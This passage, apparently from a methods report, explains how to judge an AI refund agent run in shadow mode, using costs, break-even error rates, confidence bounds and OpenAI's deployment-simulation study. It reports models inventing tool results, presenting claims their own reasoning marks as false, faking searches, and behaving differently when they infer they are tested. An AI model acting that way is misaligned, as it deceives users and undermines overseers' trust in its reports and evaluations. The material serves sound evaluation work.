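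Suppose that 40 of the 90 proposals over a limit also relied on outdated state. In one, an employee had already refunded €15 of the €40 kettle, but the planner's copy of the order didn't show it. The planner proposed refunding €40, and the validator rejected this because only €25 could still be refunded. The table shows how the counts change if the validator checks state before limits, or logs every failure.

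| Rejection reason | First failure, limits before state | First failure, state before limits | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Forbidden action | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Value over a limit | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Forbidden combination | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Outdated state | 75 | 115 | 115 |
| **Total** | **300** | **300** | **340** |

All three columns cover the same proposals. The last column adds up to more than 300 because 40 proposals failed two checks. Outdated state is the most common problem in that column, so the shop should start with its data feed. A faster feed might prevent as many as 115 rejections, since a planner that had seen the €15 refund might have proposed €25.

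The 30 malformed outputs and 60 forbidden combinations were probably caused mainly by planner errors, and a stricter schema would prevent many of them. The 45 forbidden actions were probably planner errors too, but if reviewers would have allowed many of them, the list of permitted actions is too short.

The remaining 50 values over a limit could be due to the planner or the policy, and the shop has to look at the amounts to tell which. If the planner proposed refunding ten times the price of an item, it misread the order. If it repeatedly proposed €55 for damaged goods worth €55, and the shop caps the planner's refunds at €50, the policy is the problem. Sorting the 60 false rejections by reason would help, because a rule with many of them needs attention before the planner does.

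The shop should count cases as well as rejections. In one of the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, the rules rejected 132 calls, but these came from only 83 of the 250 runs, because an agent could try again after a rejection.

### AgentX and its 268 rejected ideas

*AgentX* (AgentX Team, 2026), a paper from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, attributes most rejections to the planner's surroundings. It describes agents that invent changes to the app's recommendation software, program them and test them on users. In three weeks the agents produced 374 ideas. A validation step rejected 268, and 100 of the 106 that passed went into live experiments. AgentX was therefore a working pipeline rather than a shadow run, and its proposals were ideas for experiments, not single actions.

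| Reason for rejection | Share | Counted by the team as |
|---|---|---|
| Another experiment already uses the parameter | 64.7% | Platform |
| The idea needs user or item data that the system doesn't provide | 14.5% | Infrastructure |
| The idea breaks a hard constraint or goes beyond what the agent may change | 7.5% | Agent error |
| A switch that the idea depends on is off | 6.4% | Platform |
| The idea repeats an earlier or current experiment | 5.2% | Platform |
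| The hypothesis is weak or too risky | 1.2% | Agent error |
| The parameter or necessary code doesn't exist | 0.6% | Platform |

By this count, platform and infrastructure constraints caused 91.4% of the rejections and agent errors caused 8.7% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The AgentX team concludes that a smarter agent would help less than a program that looks up which parameters are free before the agent starts reasoning. This is a persuasive use of rejection reasons, because reasoning alone cannot reveal that a colleague reserved a parameter that morning.

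The split between agent and platform is more doubtful. An agent that repeats an old experiment, overlooks a switch or proposes to change a parameter that doesn't exist has arguably made a mistake, especially since AgentX has a database of past experiments to prevent repetition. If those three categories counted as agent errors, the agent's share would rise from 8.7% to 20.9%. The team is just as lenient towards the agent on programming failures, attributing over 95% of them to infrastructure, although 70% were wiring errors, compiler violations and badly structured branches in code the agent had written.

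The order of categories also affects these figures, because each idea received only one category, by a fixed priority that put parameter conflicts first and weak hypotheses next to last. An idea that was weak and also needed a busy parameter counted only as a conflict, so the 1.2% for weak ideas is a minimum. The team estimated that solving the conflicts would recover about two thirds of the rejected ideas, but this is a maximum, because some of those ideas might then fail for another reason.

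The percentages don't quite fit the total either, because no whole number of ideas out of 268 comes to 0.6%. All seven shares fit a total of 173 exactly, which suggests the breakdown covers only some of the rejected ideas.

### What a proposal costs

The model provider's bill is the easiest cost to find, but it covers only part of the total. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports that a similar system at the Chinese games company NetEase costs 3 to 4 yuan per iteration in model charges, excluding the company's own infrastructure and the computing needed to train the recommendation models. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which proposes comparing language models by the cost of a correct answer, lists other expenses that such figures can omit, including human checks, tool fees and time spent in queues.

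For each proposal, the shop should record:

- the model charges for every attempt, including attempts that timed out or produced nothing usable
- fees for lookups and other tools
- the delay from the customer's message to the finished proposal
- the minutes that reviewers spent on it

The record should list retries separately. In *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions against formal rules, a rejected action goes back to the model with the reason, and the model tries again. This often helps, but Reddy and colleagues describe a task in which the same rule kept blocking the agent, which failed in all five runs. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) multiplies the cost of an attempt by the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *r* of success, the average number of attempts would be 1/*r*, so a 50% chance would double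 the cost. An agent stuck in a loop doesn't have an independent chance each time, so the shop needs a cap on retries.

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful runs and took about four times as long. GPT-5 nano, the model with the lowest price per token, needed the most calls and time.

If the live system will return reasons for rejections and allow retries, the shadow run should do the same. The shop can score the first and final attempts separately, so that a planner that succeeds only after four rejections doesn't look as good as one that succeeds on the first attempt.

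A slow planner can cause rejections even when customers don't mind waiting. During the two minutes it needs, an employee may change the order, and the proposal then fails because it relies on outdated state. The shop should look at the slowest cases as well as the median, since the slowest proposals are the most likely to be out of date. In the 5G study, by contrast, each plan was ready well before the next measurement.

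### From cost per proposal to cost per acceptable proposal

A rejected proposal takes time and money but produces nothing usable. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents that write training tasks for other models, therefore reports the time spent per usable task. The agents' sessions all lasted between 41 and 48 minutes, but the time per usable task ranged from 202 to 410 minutes, mostly because some agents had far more of their work rejected. In *EnactToM* (2026), generating one candidate benchmark task cost $0.74, but each task that passed all the checks cost $9.70.

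The cost per success has to include the cost of everything the successes depended on. *FilingLoop* (2026), a test of agents that review company reports, divides the system's total cost, including recovery calls, by the number of requirements the agents fulfilled.

The 2,000 proposals in the shop's run cost $0.04 each in model charges, including retries, for a total of $80. The 600 reviews cost $1 each, for two minutes of work at $30 an hour, which adds $600. The whole run costs $680.

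The $680 comes to $0.34 for each of the 2,000 proposals. But reviewers would allow only about 1,666 of the 1,700 proposals that the validator passed, so the cost per acceptable passed proposal is $680 / 1,666, or about $0.41. The 1,666 excludes the 60 false rejections because the live system would stop them too.

Reviews make up 88% of this cost, and most of them are needed only for the evaluation. Without reviews, an acceptable passed proposal costs about $0.05. The shop should keep both figures, because it will still need some reviews after the planner starts to act. A cheaper model could save at most $80 over the four weeks, and a few extra mistakes would offset that. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) also says that a lower cost per run can raise the total cost of using agents if people have to correct more of the work.

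### The break-even error rate

These costs show what a proposal is worth only in comparison with what its execution would save or lose. Suppose each correct refund that the planner carries out saves the shop $3 of an employee's time, and each unacceptable one costs $120, including the money, the investigation and the apology. Let *S* be the saving, *L* the loss and *p* the share of executed refunds that are unacceptable. The average gain per refund is:

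(1 − *p*) × *S* − *p* × *L*

The shop breaks even when this is zero, which happens when *S* = *p* × (*S* + *L*). The break-even error rate is therefore:

*p* = *S* / (*S* + *L*) = 3 / (3 + 120) ≈ 2.4%

One unacceptable refund cancels the savings from 40 correct ones, so a tighter rule that stops one unacceptable refund is worthwhile if it sends fewer than 40 correct ones back to employees.

Reviewers would forbid about 2% of the proposals that the validator passed. At that rate, 1,000 executed refunds would save $2,940 and lose $2,400, a net gain of $540. At 3%, they would save $2,910 and lose $3,600, a net loss of $690. Because one percentage point makes that much difference, and the 2% also covers address changes and account closures, the shop needs a separate error rate for refunds before it can use the formula.

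Running costs of *c* per executed refund lower the break-even rate to (*S* − *c*) / (*S* + *L*). Model charges of five cents per refund hardly change the rate, but if an employee also checks one refund in five, at $1 per check, it falls to about 2.2%.

Employees' mistakes raise the break-even rate. The formula so far assumes that employees never pay an unacceptable refund. If they do so in 1% of cases, with the same loss of $120, each refund the planner takes over also saves the shop an average of $1.20. The break-even rate is then (3 + 1.20) / 123, or about 3.4%. The shop can estimate employees' error rate if its reviewers judge employees' actions alongside the planner's.

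### When the average loss misleads

A shadow run can measure the error rate but not the loss, because nobody paid the unacceptable refunds. The $120 figure has to come from past mistakes by employees or an estimate, and either source may leave out the worst cases.

Suppose 99 out of 100 unacceptable refunds cost $20 each, and the hundredth costs $10,020 because a fraudster exploits the weakness all weekend. The average is still $120. But there is a 94% chance that none of the six violations reviewers found in their sample is the expensive kind. If the shop estimated its average loss from those six, it would then get $20 and a break-even rate of 13%. Even among all 34 missed violations, there is a 71% chance that none is the expensive kind.

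The fraud also shows that errors aren't independent. A planner may fall for the same trick every time until somebody notices, whereas an employee who falls for it may warn colleagues the same day. One flaw can therefore cause hundreds of losses in a few days, and a small company may not be able to wait for the savings to offset them.

Money is often the wrong measure for irreversible errors. If the planner closes the wrong account and erases a customer's order history, the $3 saved on other cases doesn't restore it. The shop keeps the savings, while the customer bears much of the loss. Assigning a very high price to such an error doesn't solve the problem. At $5,000 per wrongful closure, the break-even error rate would be 0.06%, or about one in 1,700, and the shop sees far too few closures in four weeks to establish a rate that low.

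Testing for irreversibility directly is better. *POLAR* (2026) describes a checker that searches, before an agent makes a call, for a series of further calls that would completely undo it. If the checker finds none, it can block the call, ask for consent or only write to a log, depending on the setting. In tests with six agents, it blocked 1,745 calls. In the airline tests, these were mostly flight changes and cancellations, and in the shop tests, mostly returns, exchanges and cancelled orders.

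Those are ordinary tasks for a support agent, and the log doesn't show which of the blocked calls would have done harm. A strict ban on irreversible actions would therefore stop much of the useful work along with the dangerous actions. Asking for consent is more practical for the shop's account closures, where an employee can check the account before its history is gone.

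## How well shadow results predict live behaviour

The invented shop's measured error rate is about 2% and its break-even rate is 2.4%, so a slightly higher rate in live use would turn its gain into a loss. The shop therefore needs to know how closely its error rate in shadow mode matches the rate once the planner acts. There are few published comparisons. OpenAI has made an unusually large one, although it replayed old conversations instead of running the new model alongside live ones.

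### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave once people used it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
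3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grader, in this case another language model, and use the rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the newest. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI learn from their data, and software removed identifying details. The study left out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, so the main results concern ordinary chats.

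For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release. It made its forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

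### What the forecasts got right

For comparison, Williams and colleagues used a test that OpenAI already relies on in launch decisions. It consists of "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. If the new model does worse on them than the old one, the test predicts more misbehaviour after release. Nine categories of forbidden content over three releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

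This gap makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties, because neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe reply to the prompts about extremism. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right on 20 and the challenging prompts on 16. Only four of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4, the only model with forecasts registered before the team saw the results. The simulation was right on all four, and the challenging prompts on two.

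Forecasting the actual rate is more ambitious. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The table gives four of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

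| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. The largest error is in the last row, where the prediction was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

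The researchers also tested the simplest possible forecast, that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is useful for noticing large changes, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

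A factor of 1.5 is small for a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 10,000, but it would be decisive for the shop because it would turn the 2% error rate into 3%. OpenAI's figure is for chat replies and may not apply to refunds, but the shop shouldn't assume that its own forecast will be more accurate.

The same grader produced the forecasts and the real rates. If it misses half the invented tool results both before and after the release, the forecast can still look accurate. The comparison therefore tests only whether measurements carry over to live use, and the shop would still have to check the grader against human judgments.

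### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, so the users' messages were ones people had actually written to that model. Most of the largest errors remained. If the simulation had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

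The simulation generated replies through different software from the live service, and the team suspects this was the main cause. It has since corrected the fault. A shadow run can have the same defect if it uses a separate copy of the harness with slightly different settings. Soon after the planner starts to act, the shop can run OpenAI's check on itself by sending the same cases through the shadow version and comparing the proposals with what the live version did. If the two differ noticeably, something in the set-up is wrong.

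The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success, in a retrospective test. It would have found the false searches in the last row of the table, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The test covered only this one fairly common fault, so it gives little indication of how many others the search would miss.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and editing files that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

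Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to write the tools' responses, as in the stub designs described earlier. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents based on GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. This simulator could look up the tools' original responses, run commands on a copy of the code from the date of the original run, search past tool responses, and use network services with read-only access.

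The team tested realism by giving another model a real and a simulated ending of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the model chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

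This is good evidence that simulated tools can be realistic, at least to a model of the same generation. It doesn't yet show that the forecasts are accurate, because the study gives predicted rates for GPT-5.5 without comparing them with the model's behaviour after release. Programming is also a favourable case, because a simulation can get real results from a copy of the code, which isn't possible with the shop's customers.

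Williams and colleagues point out that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so their simulator reproduces failures from the original run. This is another reason for the shop to let its refund stub fail sometimes.

### How replay differs from a live shadow run

OpenAI's method and a shadow run both record what a model would do without carrying it out. OpenAI's method replays past conversations, so a team can test ten candidate models on the same ones in a few days, while a shadow run takes four weeks to collect four weeks of cases. However, the replay has to reconstruct everything the model could have looked up at the time. In a shadow run, the shop's planner reads the order as it stands now, which should remove some of the errors OpenAI encountered, though only those that come from reading data.

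In the replayed chats, an older model in the same series wrote the earlier replies. In the shop, an employee takes the earlier steps of a case, and may write and decide quite differently from the planner. The shop planner's input will therefore change more when it takes over.

The choice of conversations matters too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. In OpenAI's analysis of three models, the average error factor was 2.44 with these conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones, a respectable result for such old data. But for six categories connected with agent work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats contain few cases of an agent at work. A shop that tests an agent on another company's tickets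 will probably have the same problem.

### A silent trial in a children's hospital

In an earlier case from medicine, a model performed far worse than in its offline test as soon as it was run on current patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes this model, which uses ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to estimate whether they need surgery. Many of these swellings resolve without treatment, so the estimate is meant to help doctors avoid some painful tests and operate sooner where necessary.

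The measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

The researchers tested the model on a random fifth of the 1,643 kidneys they had on record, and it reached an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients without showing the results to the doctors. On these 523 kidneys, the AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off the model classified every kidney as needing surgery.

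The file format caused the low AUC. The old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which gave the model different inputs even after the same preparation. When the team saved the new images as JPEG files and read them in again, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61) and the affected kidney was more often the right one. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

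The repair had used the trial's own data, so the 0.85 was no longer an independent result. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the old and new cases together and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, in which the AUC was 0.91. At its cut-off, the model identified 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but cleared only 54% of those that did not, compared with 69% in the original test.

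A support agent can fail just as completely if the test data gave amounts in euros and the live system gives them in cents. A silent trial is very good at finding such faults. Kwong and colleagues compared their model's performance on old data with its performance in silent use, but they don't report how it performed once doctors could see its estimates. Their result therefore supports running a silent trial but doesn't show how well one predicts live use.

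The wider medical literature can't yet show how much performance usually changes between silent trials and live use, because the trials' methods vary too much for anyone to pool the results. A 2026 scoping review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found that silent trials around the world differed greatly in how they were conducted and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some used measures of no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after its development and found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from radiology.

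### When an error changes the next input

During live execution, a mistake can affect later steps. Suppose 98% of the planner's steps are acceptable and each case takes ten steps. If errors are independent, about 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰) will have no errors, so nearly one in five will contain at least one despite the high per-step score.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the planner gets a fifth of its steps wrong in one confusing case out of ten and makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but now about 91% of cases are flawless, so the 82% estimate can be too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because the planner may do worse in situations created by its own earlier actions than in those that employees prepared.

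These percentages measure how often something goes wrong, but not how bad it gets. If the planner opens the wrong order at the second step, it may then refund the wrong item, send an e-mail about it and close the ticket, with each step sensible given the last. The same problem arises in imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that such a program's total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, which is now a standard result in the field.

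The reasoning is short. Let *ε* be the chance of an error at each step while everything has gone well so far, and *T* the number of steps. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is at most *ε*. In the worst case, the program never recovers, and the error spoils that step and all *T* − *t* steps after it. Adding this up over all possible first errors gives at most

*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *ε* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

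spoiled steps on average. If the program always recovers at once, the average is only *ε* × *T*. The table shows the difference for an error rate of 2%, with exact values in the last column.

| Steps in a case | Cases without an error | Spoiled steps per case, immediate recovery | Spoiled steps per case, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 45% | 0.8 | 12.8 |

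Going from ten steps to 20 doubles the damage if the planner recovers from its mistakes and nearly quadruples it if it doesn't. The near-quadrupling is a worst case, and most support work falls between the two, since an employee or a puzzled customer often notices the mistake. A shadow run that scores only the next action can't show whether the shop's planner would recover, because it measures *ε* and then returns the planner to a situation in which nothing has gone wrong.

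In early experiments for OpenAI's study, however, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of conversation instead of one, and their forecasts didn't improve meaningfully. This small piece of evidence suggests that simulating one reply at a time may be enough for short chats. But a chat reply doesn't change a database, so the finding gives little reassurance about a planner that issues refunds and closes accounts.

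### Recorded drives and a planner that steers

Researchers in automated driving have measured the same gap. In a recorded, or open-loop, test, the planner sees a few seconds of a real drive and proposes where to go next. Its proposal doesn't change the rest of the recording. In an interactive, or closed-loop, test, the planner steers a simulated car, and the other cars react to it. A shadow run is more like the open-loop test.

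In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. They compared the planners' rankings on the two kinds of test using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The traditional score on recorded drives is the distance between the planner's path and the human driver's. For seven planners, the correlation between this distance and the interactive score was −0.36. A smaller distance is better, so a perfect predictor would give −1, and with only seven planners −0.36 could easily be chance. The planner that kept closest to the human driver came second to last when it had to steer. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a simple program, given only the car's own speed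 and acceleration and no view of the road, matched the best scores for closeness to the human path.

A newer recorded test uses rules to score the proposed path on whether the car would hit something or leave the road, how close it would come to a collision, how smoothly it would drive and how much progress it would make. For eight planners, the correlation between this score and the interactive one was 0.90. The same contrast probably applies to the support agent. Checking its proposals against written policy resembles the rule-based score, and looks like a better guide to live performance than measuring agreement with the employee, which resembles the distance to the human path.

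Even the better score ranked some planners in the wrong order. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, came third on recorded drives but fifth when it steered. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time. Of the separate measures, progress predicted the interactive result best (0.83). Collision avoidance predicted it only weakly (0.45), partly because all eight planners had nearly perfect scores for it. A support agent that hands every awkward case to a person would look similarly safe in a shadow run but save the staff little work once live. The shop should therefore count hand-overs as well as violations.

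The comparison covers only eight planners, its results come from different papers, and its interactive test was a simulation. The finding about distance is better supported, because *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a different simulator and also found almost no correlation between distance scores and interactive results.

Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In that work, errors on recorded drives did predict failures in interactive tests, but only among planners with the same basic design. If this holds for support agents, a shadow run is more reliable for choosing between two versions of the shop's planner than between planners from two suppliers.

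The gap arises partly because small deviations add up when the planner steers, as each one changes where the car is at the next decision. The recorded cars also never brake for the planner or block its way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that recorded tests often penalise valid alternatives, and it recommends that any strong claim rest on both recorded tests and tests where the planner steers. For the shop, this would mean adding runs with stubs and simulated customers to the shadow run.

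### People adapt to the system

During the shadow run, customers and employees have no reason to change their behaviour. Once the planner issues refunds, customers may discover that using the word "cracked" gets their money back within a minute, and some will tell others. The shop measured its 2% error rate before customers had learned this, so the live rate may be higher.

Employees' behaviour changes too. The problems that El Arab and colleagues list in clinical use include automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking), extra work for staff, and feedback loops in which a system changes the conditions it operates under. In the shop, the planner would take over the easy refunds, and employees would see mainly difficult or suspicious ones. They might become stricter with everyone, or lose practice with ordinary cases and overlook the planner's mistakes in them.

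OpenAI's study measured a little of this. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations people had begun with GPT-5.2 to its replies in conversations begun with GPT-5.4. The difference was modest, at most the factor of about 2.5 mentioned earlier. But the team collected the new conversations one to three weeks after the release, which left users little time to change their habits, and those users had only moved from one ChatGPT model to the next. The researchers warn against applying the result to a model with substantially new abilities, and an agent newly able to pay refunds fits that description.

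Behaviour also drifts while the model stays the same. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The study suggests using the most recent conversations for forecasts. This is a reason for the shop not to rely on a spring shadow run when the planner starts work in the Christmas season.

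### Rare events

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The shop has 2,000 proposals, so a failure that occurs once in 200,000 would have a 1% chance of appearing among them.

Finding a fault also depends on recognising it. For GPT-5.4, the team's statistical test could rule out new kinds of misalignment only above a rate of about three in 100,000, and only by assuming that the search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

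Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and then adjust the measured rates to account for this. The shop could oversample suspected fraud in the same way, provided it knows how to recognise fraud. OpenAI also still uses adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model fail.

Some rare failures, such as a double payment after a slow confirmation, can happen only when the planner's actions are executed, so a longer shadow run wouldn't reveal them.

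### When the model infers that nothing is real

Every forecast in this section depends on the model behaving the same way whether or not its actions are executed. A model that infers it is being tested may be more careful, because its training rewarded good behaviour in tests. It may also be more careless, because an action that is never executed, such as issuing a refund, harms no one. In either case, its live behaviour could differ from its shadow results.

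OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. OpenAI reports that the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests. Conventional tests often contained crude clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities.

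A model may recognise a test when asked without having thought about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning. In real use, GPT-5.2 reasoned about who might be checking its work in 0.12% of conversations. In conventional tests the share ranged from 0.84% to 76%, and was highest in tests for cheating or deception. The replayed conversations were also close to real use on this measure. These counts include only suspicions that the model writes down, which a later model might not do.

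These results favour shadow runs, which begin with real customer messages. But the measurements come from one model and ordinary chats. A planner that continues after a suppressed action receives more clues that its actions aren't being executed, such as a dry-run flag or an order that hasn't changed after a refund was reported as successful. Its later proposals in a case may therefore not reflect its normal behaviour, even if the first one does.

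The shop should give the planner the same instructions in the shadow run as in live use, with no mention of a trial. Once the planner has begun to act, the shop can also show another model a mixture of shadow and live cases and ask it to tell them apart. If that model does no better than chance, the planner probably had few clues either, though a more capable planner might notice clues that the other model missed.

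## How many proposals are enough

The invented shop's reviewers read 300 of the proposals that the validator had passed and judged that six of them, or 2%, should be forbidden. Another 300 might have contained three bad proposals, or ten. Before the shop compares its error rate with a break-even rate, it has to know how far the true rate could be from the measured one. That range is easiest to work out when reviewers find no bad proposals.

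### What a clean record rules out

Suppose reviewers read *n* independent proposals and find no errors. If the planner's true error rate is *p*, each proposal is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible is the solution of

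(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, error rates up to about 1% are still plausible, and it takes about 3,000 clean cases to lower that limit to 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995.

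The limit is called an upper 95% confidence bound. A team that always calculates its bounds this way will set them below the true rate in at most 5% of its trials. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below a particular bound.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The usual margin of error is useless when there are no errors, because it comes out as zero, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such approximate methods don't apply in that case.

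A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the errors, as with the observer's 26 silent days. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives a similar warning. If the shop's reviewers recognise only 80% of unacceptable proposals, the true rate of such proposals could plausibly be as high as about 1.2% even after 300 clean reviews.

### Refunds, address changes and closures

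If reviewers do find errors, the exact bound is the rate at which a result this good or better would occur 5% of the time. For one error in 220 refunds, the equation includes the chance of no errors and the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)²²⁰ + 220 × *p* × (1 − *p*)²¹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 2.1%. The table shows the 300 reviewed proposals by action class.

| Action class | Reviewed | Unacceptable | Measured rate | Upper 95% bound |
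|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 220 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Address changes | 65 | 5 | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| Account closures | 15 | 0 | 0% | 18.1% |
| **All** | **300** | **6** | **2.0%** | **3.9%** |

Only refunds have an upper bound on their error rate below 2.4%, the rate at which the losses from bad refunds cancel the savings from good ones. Address changes are clearly worse, since even the lower 95% bound on their error rate is about 3.1%. All 15 proposed closures were correct, but with so few proposals the error rate could still be as high as 18%, using the formula for a clean record in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

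The pooled 2% is not the rate for any of the three classes, and it would rise if more customers moved house, even if the planner did not change. Drug researchers have the same problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three separately to groups of patients by age and sex. In the 5G study, one model broke the rules in 5 of 22 calls and the other in 8 of 22. Pandey and Küpper give exact 95% intervals of 8–45% and 17–59%, and treat the combined 13 in 44 as only descriptive because the two models' rates differ.

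Using three separate bounds also raises the shop's risk of error. Each bound is too low up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 15%. Williams and colleagues allowed for this in their search for new misbehaviour by dividing the 5% among the ten new kinds they thought possible. Dividing it by three would raise the shop's bound for refunds to 2.7%, which is above the break-even rate. The shop needs this correction if it intends to approve whichever class happens to pass, but not if it named refunds as its only candidate before the run.

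An upper bound on the error rate helps in deciding whether the planner might lose money, but it poorly predicts how much the planner will earn. Each refund gains the shop about $2.44 on average at the measured error rate, but only $0.37 at the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and argues for combining the data with what is already known. The choice of starting assumption matters most when data are scarce. Williams and colleagues add half an error to the error count and one case to the total, which would put the closure error rate at 3.1%. Another common method adds one error and two cases, which gives 5.9%. Fifteen closures are too few to show which estimate is closer to the true rate.

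### Several proposals from one customer

These bounds assume that every proposal is independent evidence. But a planner that misunderstands a customer's message may repeat the mistake each time the case comes up. Suppose the 220 reviewed refunds come from only 44 customers, with five proposals each, because the harness asked for a new proposal whenever a case developed. The usual correction is the *design effect*:

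1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

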